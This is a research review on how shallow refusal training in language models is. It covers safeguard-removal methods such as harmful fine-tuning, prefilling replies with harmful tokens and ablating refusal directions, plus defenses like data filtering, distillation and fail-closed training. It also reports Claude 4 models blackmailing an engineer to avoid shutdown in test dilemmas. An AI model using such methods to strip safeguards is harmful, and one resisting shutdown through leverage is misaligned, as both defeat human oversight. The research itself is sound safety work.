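In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed and restored refusal. As few as 13 harmful examples seriously weakened refusal in Llama 3.1 and GLM-4, while Gemma 2 resisted most of their attempts even with 390. They then put Llama 3.1 through five rounds, each with 390 harmful examples followed by 950 safety examples.

Removal and restoration training both became less effective with each round. The model gave fewer unsafe replies after each successive removal and more after each successive restoration. Its general ability also declined modestly. If savings simply built up, each step should have worked at least as well as in the previous round.

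General damage could explain the weaker removals, because a damaged model gives fewer usable harmful answers. It less easily explains why the restored models became less safe. More likely, each kind of training left effects that the next didn't fully undo, so some refusal remained after removal and some compliance with harmful requests remained after restoration. The method may have contributed, since each round froze the existing weights and trained a small set of additional ones. Retraining all the weights might have undone more.

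## Where refusal changes in the reply and in the network

Researchers have tried to find where a model changes when a few examples remove or restore refusal. Some looked at positions in the reply, others at directions in the activations or at layers of the network. If refusal training changed only one such place, most of the base model might remain intact, including whatever it needs to comply with harmful requests.

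### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models with their base versions one token at a time. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They gave both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, then measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were:

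D(k) = KL(aligned model's prediction for token k ‖ base model's prediction for token k)

Suppose the aligned model has a 99% probability of starting a refusal at the first token, and the base model has a 10% probability. If we count only whether the token starts a refusal, the divergence D is about 2.2. Fifty tokens into the harmful answer, the two models might give the same next word probabilities of 95% and 93%, and D would be about 0.003. In the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

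This measurement compares the aligned model with the base model, which many studies of refusal don't do. If refusal training had erased the knowledge behind the harmful answers, the two models should predict the later tokens of those answers differently. The low divergence on those tokens is fair evidence that the knowledge survived. But most tokens in a harmful answer are ordinary words that any language model can predict, so a change in the few that carry the dangerous details would hardly affect the average divergence.

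The models' behavior fits the measurement. When Qi and colleagues started the Llama 2 chat model's reply with tokens from a harmful answer, attacks succeeded 42% of the time with five tokens and 57% with 40.

Conversely, starting a reply with a refusal makes base models less likely to answer harmfully. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 14.4% when its reply began with "I apologize" and 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". This comes close to the control missing from Guo and colleagues' experiment, which started replies with "I'm sorry". A model that has never had refusal training can show a larger drop than one of their models did, so the drop alone is not evidence that refusal training survived.

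Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why safety training concentrates on the opening of a reply. People who write example replies don't start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation, so it is rarely penalized for one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* formalizes its argument that training has little to correct later in a refusal with a theorem. If a base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its prediction is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's scores. When ε is 0.02, the gradient bound is 0.2C. However, the base models in the paper's measurements gave the later tokens of a refusal a probability of only about one half, so the theorem describes an extreme case.

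Fine-tuning attacks also change the start of the reply most. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. In another experiment, they penalized departures from the original model's predictions during fine-tuning, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly after that. Attack success after harmful fine-tuning was 4.6% with the penalty and 88.9% without it. After harmless training on summarizing dialogues, it was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it.

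Protecting the opening of the reply therefore works, at least when the company running the fine-tuning can impose the penalty. Its success, like that of the continual-learning defenses, doesn't show whether fine-tuning makes a model forget refusal or teaches it to comply.

### Beyond the opening

Models become less likely to refuse as a harmful reply gets longer, but they can apparently still recognize the harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started replies with up to thousands of tokens of harmful text. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 refused at most 1.3% of the requests on any of four benchmarks. Inserting the formatting tokens that normally come just before a reply made well-aligned models refuse in the middle of an answer. Probes on the activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, though a classifier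 that saw only the text might also do well, since a long harmful answer contains many words that indicate harm.

Distance from the start of a reply isn't all that matters, either. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports that a short harmful passage can turn a reply harmful even after a long stretch of refusal.

The training method also affects how far into the reply the change extends. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes safety training for models that reason before they answer. The trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's throughout the reply on safety data, but diverged little on general data. Even when the text changes throughout, the reasoning may not affect the decision to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that in current reasoning models, the activations at the start of the reasoning already strongly indicate whether the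 model will refuse, and that later deliberation about safety has limited influence.

### One direction or several

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues removed one direction from chat models' activations at every layer and token. The models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers concluded that this direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Others, including Du and colleagues, later used the same kind of intervention.

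Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues searched for sets of perpendicular directions that control refusal both individually and in any mixture without negative weights. They call the region formed by these mixtures a cone, and they found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

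Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same proportions, and the refusals differed mainly in style. But when the safety direction was removed, safety refusals stopped, while the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were too vague or beyond its abilities.

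If adding a direction makes a model refuse, that doesn't show that its refusals normally depend on that direction, since several quite different directions have the same effect. Removing the direction is a better test of dependence, but even if the model then stops refusing, the direction may be only a small part of what it uses to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* cites a study in which disabling a single neuron was enough to get around refusal, but this doesn't show that refusal originates in that neuron.

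Models also differ in how much of their refusal depends on a single direction. Lee and colleagues took models that had lost refusal through harmful fine-tuning and brought it back by restoring the original model's activations at one layer. They then restored only the main direction in which the original and fine-tuned activations differed. In OLMo 2, this recovered 89% to 100% as much refusal as restoring the full activations, but in Llama 3.1 and Yi it recovered at most 39% as much.

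### Sharpness in the last layer

Guo and colleagues looked for the layers where harmless fine-tuning disrupts refusal. Their first measure, Fisher sharpness, is about how sensitive the model's refusals are to small changes in its weights. For each harmful request i, they computed gᵢ, the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to one block of weights. They then averaged over N requests:

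F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The sharpness λ, the largest eigenvalue of F, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to moving the weights in the most sensitive direction. Moving them a small distance d in that direction changes the predictions by a KL divergence of about ½λd², so doubling λ doubles the divergence for the same d.

They measured sharpness in the version of Llama 3.1 trained on 10,000 extra refusal examples, before and after training it on 100 ordinary instructions. Sharpness fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer, in the output weights of the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For comparison, they trained another copy on science questions, then on the same 100 instructions, and measured sharpness for correct science answers. Sharpness in that copy's last layer rose only 1.2-fold.

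Some of this contrast probably reflects how much each behavior had already changed. Refusal had mostly collapsed, whereas the science model still answered 77% of its questions correctly, down from 91%. For a single token with probability p, the squared gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own score is (1 − p)², so a fall in p from 90% to about 67% is enough to multiply it by 11.2. But a less probable refusal should tend to raise the gradients in every layer, so their fall in the middle layers suggests that something more specific happened at the end of the network.

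Sharpness shows where the model is now sensitive to further changes. Training may have made its most important changes elsewhere, so Guo and colleagues also examined what the layers compute.

### Reading the layers and swapping their activations

A technique called the logit lens takes the activations after each layer and applies the model's final readout to them, as if the remaining layers did not exist. Guo and colleagues did this at the first position of the reply and calculated a margin:

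margin = highest score of any refusal token − highest score of any compliance token

In the aligned model, the margin became positive near the output. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning overrode the refusal signal without erasing it. A base model would be a useful control, because its scores for words such as "sorry" might also rise even though it had never learned to refuse.

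The first token can also be a poor guide to whether a model will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) used the logit lens on a reasoning model and found that the model's late layers suppressed refusal tokens and favored openings such as "Okay", whether or not it went on to refuse. The opening mostly served to start the reasoning.

Guo and colleagues then tested cause and effect with activation patching. They ran the aligned and fine-tuned models on the same request and copied the aligned model's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model, again only at the first position of the reply. They scored each patch by how much of the difference between the two models it recovered:

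effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (aligned margin − fine-tuned margin)

The effect grew with depth, and patching the last layer recovered 96.9% of the aligned model's margin. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the last layer is the dominant cause of the change. But this patch would recover nearly the whole margin wherever the damage was, because only the readout comes after the last layer, and the patch gives it exactly the input it would have received in the aligned model. Lee and colleagues use the same kind of patch as a ceiling and compare their other patches against it.

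The weaker effect of earlier patches is more informative because it shows that the later layers could still turn the aligned model's activations toward compliance. But it may exaggerate those layers' role, because the patch replaced the activations at only one position, and the layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activations for the rest of the prompt.

### A depth that moves

Lee and colleagues studied models that had stopped refusing after harmful fine-tuning. They patched one layer at every token of the prompt and the reply, and counted refusals instead of measuring a margin. Patching the early layers had almost no effect, but from a certain depth on, refusal returned abruptly. Patching in activations from a harmless prompt did not restore refusal, so the patch had to carry information about the harmful request.

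They define the transition depth as the first layer they tested where patching restored at least half as much refusal as patching the last layer. After training on 100 harmful examples, it was about halfway through the Llama, Tulu and OLMo models, about two thirds of the way through Qwen 2.5 and four fifths of the way through Yi. It also depended on the amount of harmful data, and was only three eighths of the way through Llama after five examples.

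The researchers then froze the layers up to this depth during harmful fine-tuning. This helped in several models when there were few harmful examples, but failed when there were more. The transition depth moved above the frozen layers, so the training had removed refusal in another way.

This can happen, for example, in an invented network with four layers that each raise or lower a score. The network refuses if the final score is above zero. At first, each layer adds 1, for a total of 4. Harmful fine-tuning changes every layer equally, so each subtracts 1 and the total is −4.

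| Original activations copied after | Score there | Remaining layers add | Final score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | −3 | −2 | 25% |
| Layer 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 50% |
| Layer 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 75% |
| Layer 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

Patching restores refusal from layer 3 on and has the largest effect at layer 4, even though the damage is the same in all four layers. If the researchers freeze the first three layers, those layers still add a total of 3, but fine-tuning can make the fourth subtract 4, which brings the total to −1, and the network complies. Only a patch after layer 4 would then restore refusal, so the transition depth has moved too.

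When patching restores refusal, that refusal comes partly from the model that supplied the activations. A base model might respond to the patch in the same way, so the result doesn't show that the attacked model kept its own refusal mechanism. The same limitation applies to adding a refusal direction.

### Bottom, middle or last?

Zheng and colleagues locate the change at the opposite end of the network from where Guo and colleagues do. In their experiment with invented biographies, the weight updates changed direction after the first 150 steps, most clearly in the bottom layers, nearest the input. Changes in the activations also seemed to start there and spread upward.

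When Zheng and colleagues froze the bottom seven layers and stopped training early, accuracy on the old questions was 44%, compared with 11% without freezing. They also froze the bottom six layers of the Llama 2 chat model while fine-tuning it on the ten examples that had removed its refusals. The model then answered 1.15% of harmful requests, compared with 99.8% without freezing. With three layers frozen, it answered about 80%. They say they present freezing as evidence that spurious forgetting happens in safety training, not as a defense against jailbreaks.

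This need not conflict with the later failures of freezing, because ten examples are few and Lee and colleagues also found that freezing could help with small amounts of data. Lee and colleagues compared it with freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network, which shows whether the position of the frozen layers matters or only their number. Zheng and colleagues did not make this comparison in their safety experiment.

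A fourth approach copies weights instead of activations. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from two safety-trained models into related models without that training. They tested the modified models on requests that only the safety-trained models had refused. In the pair based on Qwen, copying all the MLP weights transferred 17 to 27 of 30 refusals, depending on the benchmark, while copying the attention weights transferred 2 to 10. When they added MLP weights four layers at a time, choosing the most effective group at each step, layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. But in five of the six, adding another group sometimes reduced refusal, so the groups' effects don't simply add up.

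| Study | Place | What the method measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Bottom layers | Where successive stages of training move the weights differently, and whether freezing those layers preserves the behavior |
| Guo and colleagues | Last layer | Where refusal is sensitive to small weight changes, and how patching one token affects the choice of opening |
| Lee and colleagues | A depth that varies | How early the original activations must enter for the remaining layers to produce a refusal |
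| Zong and colleagues | MLP weights, especially in layers 8 to 11 | Which weights can give refusal to a model that lacks it |

The studies also differed in the models they used, the behaviors they removed and the data they used to remove them, so their findings could all be correct for their own cases. Lee and colleagues cite a precedent from research on editing facts, in which Hase and colleagues found that the layer that appears to hold a fact isn't the best one to edit. A model computes refusal over a series of layers, and an intervention can succeed at any layer whose output later layers depend on.

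Refusal is therefore "shallow in layers" only in the sense that changing a few layers is enough to switch it on or off in a particular model, after a particular kind of training. Refusal training may still have changed the other layers, and protecting only the few that switch refusal may not protect it. Even if a simple switch near the output controls refusal, the model may also have lost from its earlier layers some of the knowledge it needs for harmful answers. To test this, researchers would have to turn the switch off and compare the accuracy of the model's answers with the base model's.

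## Comparison cases: knowledge never learned, knowledge unlearned, and safety training meant to go deeper

To claim that refusal training only suppressed some knowledge, we need to compare the refusal-trained model with one that actually lacks that knowledge. Ordinary base models don't qualify because they learned it in pretraining, so researchers have pretrained models without it.

### Filtering the pretraining data

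Stephen Casper, whose 2023 post argued that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, later helped to test keeping knowledge out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models on 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on the full dataset. For the others, they removed text about dual-use biology, which can help with both medicine and weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

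The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they never showed the model the options together and instead compared the probability it gave each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering hardly reduced their general knowledge.

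O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the removed topics by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for more than ten times as long as models given existing safeguards after pretraining. The researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, because the texts and questions they borrowed cost over $200,000 to produce.

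Some of this resistance may come from the models lacking related biology that would have made the dangerous facts easier to learn. The filter erred on the side of removing too much, so it probably removed that biology as well as the facts themselves.

Another of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks is better evidence about suppression. They fine-tuned filtered models and circuit-broken models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the dangerous topics. Circuit breaking is applied after pretraining and pushes a model's activations on dangerous text away from their original directions. Before any fine-tuning, it worked about as well as filtering. The fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. If the Wikipedia text had taught the dangerous knowledge, the filtered models should have learned it too, so the circuit-broken models must have had it all along.

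This test is one of the few in this literature with both a control model that was never trained on the relevant knowledge and retraining data that leaves out the answers. It shows that circuit breaking suppresses knowledge, but it doesn't show that refusal training does, and the models had no instruction training. The researchers released their models, so others could train one built on filtered data and one built on unfiltered data to refuse, undo the refusals with harmless data, and compare the answers.

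Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense they tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

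The researchers also added false biology to the training data, expecting this to reduce the models' knowledge further, but fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology, which helped them exploit patterns in the test. A model that never learned a subject can therefore score higher without having learned the facts.

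### Equal behavior, different histories

A filtered model and an unfiltered one behave differently from the start, which complicates comparing how fast they learn. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by first making the models behave alike.

They pretrained one small transformer (100 million parameters) on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text until their predictions hardly differed. They also distilled the English-only model in the same way into a third, randomly initialized network.

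All three models now predicted Korean as badly as a model that had never learned it. But when the researchers trained them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which improved at nearly the same speed. This held at every learning rate they tried. They found the same pattern with arithmetic, where one model had learned multiplication and division and the other only addition and subtraction.

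This is among the cleanest evidence that models can have different training histories that their behavior doesn't reveal. In the savings experiment on invented facts, the learned facts still had a head start in the model's answers when relearning began, and Zhou had to adjust for it. Here, the head start was almost gone. The third network went through the same copying and still learned slowly, which rules out the possibility that copying made any model easier to teach.

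Two networks can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds, because a training step depends on the weights as well as the output. Take a network whose output is a × b, where b is the strength of a feature and a is how much the readout uses it. An old network has b = 5 and a fresh one has b = 0.1, but both have a = 0, so both output zero and no test of their outputs can tell them apart. Suppose we train each toward an output of 1, with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01. The first step changes a by 0.01 × b, which raises the old network's output to 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 and the fresh one's to only 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

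Knowing Korean may not explain the whole advantage. The bilingual model had also trained on twice as much text, and learning any second language might have helped. The speech-recognition study controlled for this by first training a comparison model on a different language, and a model pretrained on English and Turkish could be the comparison here. The outputs also matched only on average, on these two kinds of text.

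Training the bilingual model to copy one that can't read Korean was in one respect stricter than refusal training, because it had to match the other model's probabilities at every token, while a model trained to refuse only has to decline. If the copying left its Korean ability in place, refusal training of similar length probably leaves the knowledge behind harmful answers in place too. The length matters because the bilingual transformer in the drift experiments lost most of its French within 1,000 steps of English-only training. Copying also kept Korean text in the training data, which may have helped preserve the features for reading it. Refusal training likewise keeps harmful requests in the data, but usually not the harmful answers.

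### How distillation removes an ability

The fresh network didn't learn the unwanted ability because it could learn only what its teacher's outputs revealed. Lee, Foote and colleagues used this to make unlearning more thorough. They applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model, then distilled the result into a network with random weights. The new network kept most of the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones far more slowly than its teacher, in some cases almost as slowly as a model pretrained on filtered data. Distilling into a pretrained model wouldn't have this effect if that model already had the unwanted ability, as the bilingual model did.

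Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing it by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the network is entirely random. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to α, while for arithmetic it improved meaningfully only once α reached about 0.55. At the strongest settings, the method matched full retraining on filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much computation.

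The results were weaker when the researchers tried to remove weapons-related knowledge from Gemma 2, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. Relearning slowed, but the model's MMLU score fell by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think they distilled on too little text, equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

So erasure can be partial. In these experiments, the old ability survived in the old weights, and the more of those weights the researchers destroyed, the more of the model's other abilities they had to rebuild.

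### Several routes to refusal

Some researchers try to make refusal itself less shallow instead of erasing harmful abilities. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from the finding that models have several refusal directions but often stop refusing when they lose just one. They tested six kinds of jailbreak, and all six reduced how strongly harmful prompts activated that direction, by as much as 83%.

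Extra refusal directions help only if they don't fail together. Suppose a jailbreak has a 50% chance of disabling any one direction. It would disable all five directions in a model about 3% of the time if they fail independently, but half the time if they always fail together.

Coalson and Hong therefore train a model to refuse without the routes it already has. They find a direction whose removal stops refusal, remove it from the activations at every layer, and train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. Then they find the next direction, remove both, and train again. After k rounds, each activation vector h on a harmful prompt becomes

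h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all k directions. The model can't refuse by using any of them, so it has to develop another way. On harmless prompts nothing is removed, and a penalty keeps the model's outputs close to the original's.

Attack success averaged 1.6% across the six jailbreaks, 90% to 97% lower than for the untreated models. The trained models still answered an average of 88.5% of harmless prompts, more than models trained with the other robust methods.

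Refusal in these models is less shallow in that it no longer depends on one direction. This redundancy might slow harmful fine-tuning, but low jailbreak rates are not evidence that it does, because a jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can alter every route to refusal at once. Harmful fine-tuning has already succeeded even with some layers frozen.

### Training on reasons

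Safety training can also be shallow because it is narrow. When Anthropic put its Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own, some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted largely of chat conversations without tools. They argue that in situations the training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

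They first tried training Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. The table shows how often the model misbehaved on three tests after different kinds of training.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
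| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because the training looked so different from the test. In the training data, the model advised a user who faced a dilemma, while in the test the model faced the dilemma itself and had to act. The advice data also produced the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test scores but didn't reduce misbehavior on held-out audits, so it made the test a worse guide to the model's behavior elsewhere.

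Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone. It is less clear that including reasons caused the improvement. When they skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act), misbehavior rose from about 1% to 19%. The unrevised advice presumably contained reasons too, so the quality of the reasons, or of the replies in general, may matter more than whether reasons are included.

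They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This improvement survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the earlier training. The experiment tested whether the two kinds of training work together, and it provides little evidence about whether training on a customer's data or a hundred harmful examples would undo the improvement. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on alignment training designed by AI agents and similarly acknowledged that it had not tested whether the gains would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

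A model that behaves well in many situations may still be easy to fine-tune into behaving badly. To test whether training on reasons also makes good behavior harder to undo, researchers could train one model on reasons and another on demonstrations until both behaved equally well on the same tests. They could then fine-tune both on the same harmful examples and count the steps until each began to behave badly.

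Even getting safety training to generalize broadly remains hard. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The December 2026 post describes the team's research plans, not an experiment, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues picked out the methods that generalized best, and their own first attempt had the problem Lindsey describes.

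### Whether to erase a disposition

If suppression is fragile, erasure is a reasonable goal for facts such as the steps for making a pathogen more transmissible, which come from a small share of the pretraining documents and are hard to rediscover. It is less suited to a disposition to comply with harmful requests, because most of that disposition is the disposition to do what the user asks, which developers want to keep. A model that had never answered a harmful request could probably still learn to do so from a few examples, since models have learned it even from harmless ones. Erasing the disposition might therefore make an attacker run only a few more training steps.

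Filtering also works less well on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic and harmful text out of the pretraining data. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes less robust to certain attacks than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to resist it. When O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini and colleagues' models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning for longer. They speculate that the two groups' explanation applies to tendencies such as toxicity or attempted compliance, which require no precise knowledge, but not to technical facts.

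Filtering the fine-tuning data can also fail to remove unwanted traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied odd traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning, including blackmail in a contrived scenario and confusion about dates. They traced these two traits largely to the "teacher" model that had written the training replies. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the replies removed the traits, while deleting the prompts did not. A disposition can apparently reach a model through examples that don't visibly display it. In the distillation experiments, by contrast, the fresh networks picked up little of their teachers' unwanted abilities.

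A model needs some knowledge of harm to refuse well. It has to recognize when a question about ventilation in a crowded building is really about spreading a poison, and know enough chemistry not to refuse a question about household bleach. But recognizing a dangerous request usually takes much less knowledge than fulfilling it, just as a security guard can spot a bomb threat without knowing how to build a bomb. Developers could therefore try to remove the precise details and keep the general understanding, though it will be hard to decide what to remove in subjects where the same details are useful for both medicine and weapons.

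Some of that knowledge may not need to be erased. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could pair a filtered model with a database of dual-use information that only trusted users can access. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, from Anthropic in July 2026, describes another approach, which confines dual-use knowledge to separate modules that a developer can switch on or off. If anyone can download the model's weights, the switch would restrict access only if the developer left the module out of the release.
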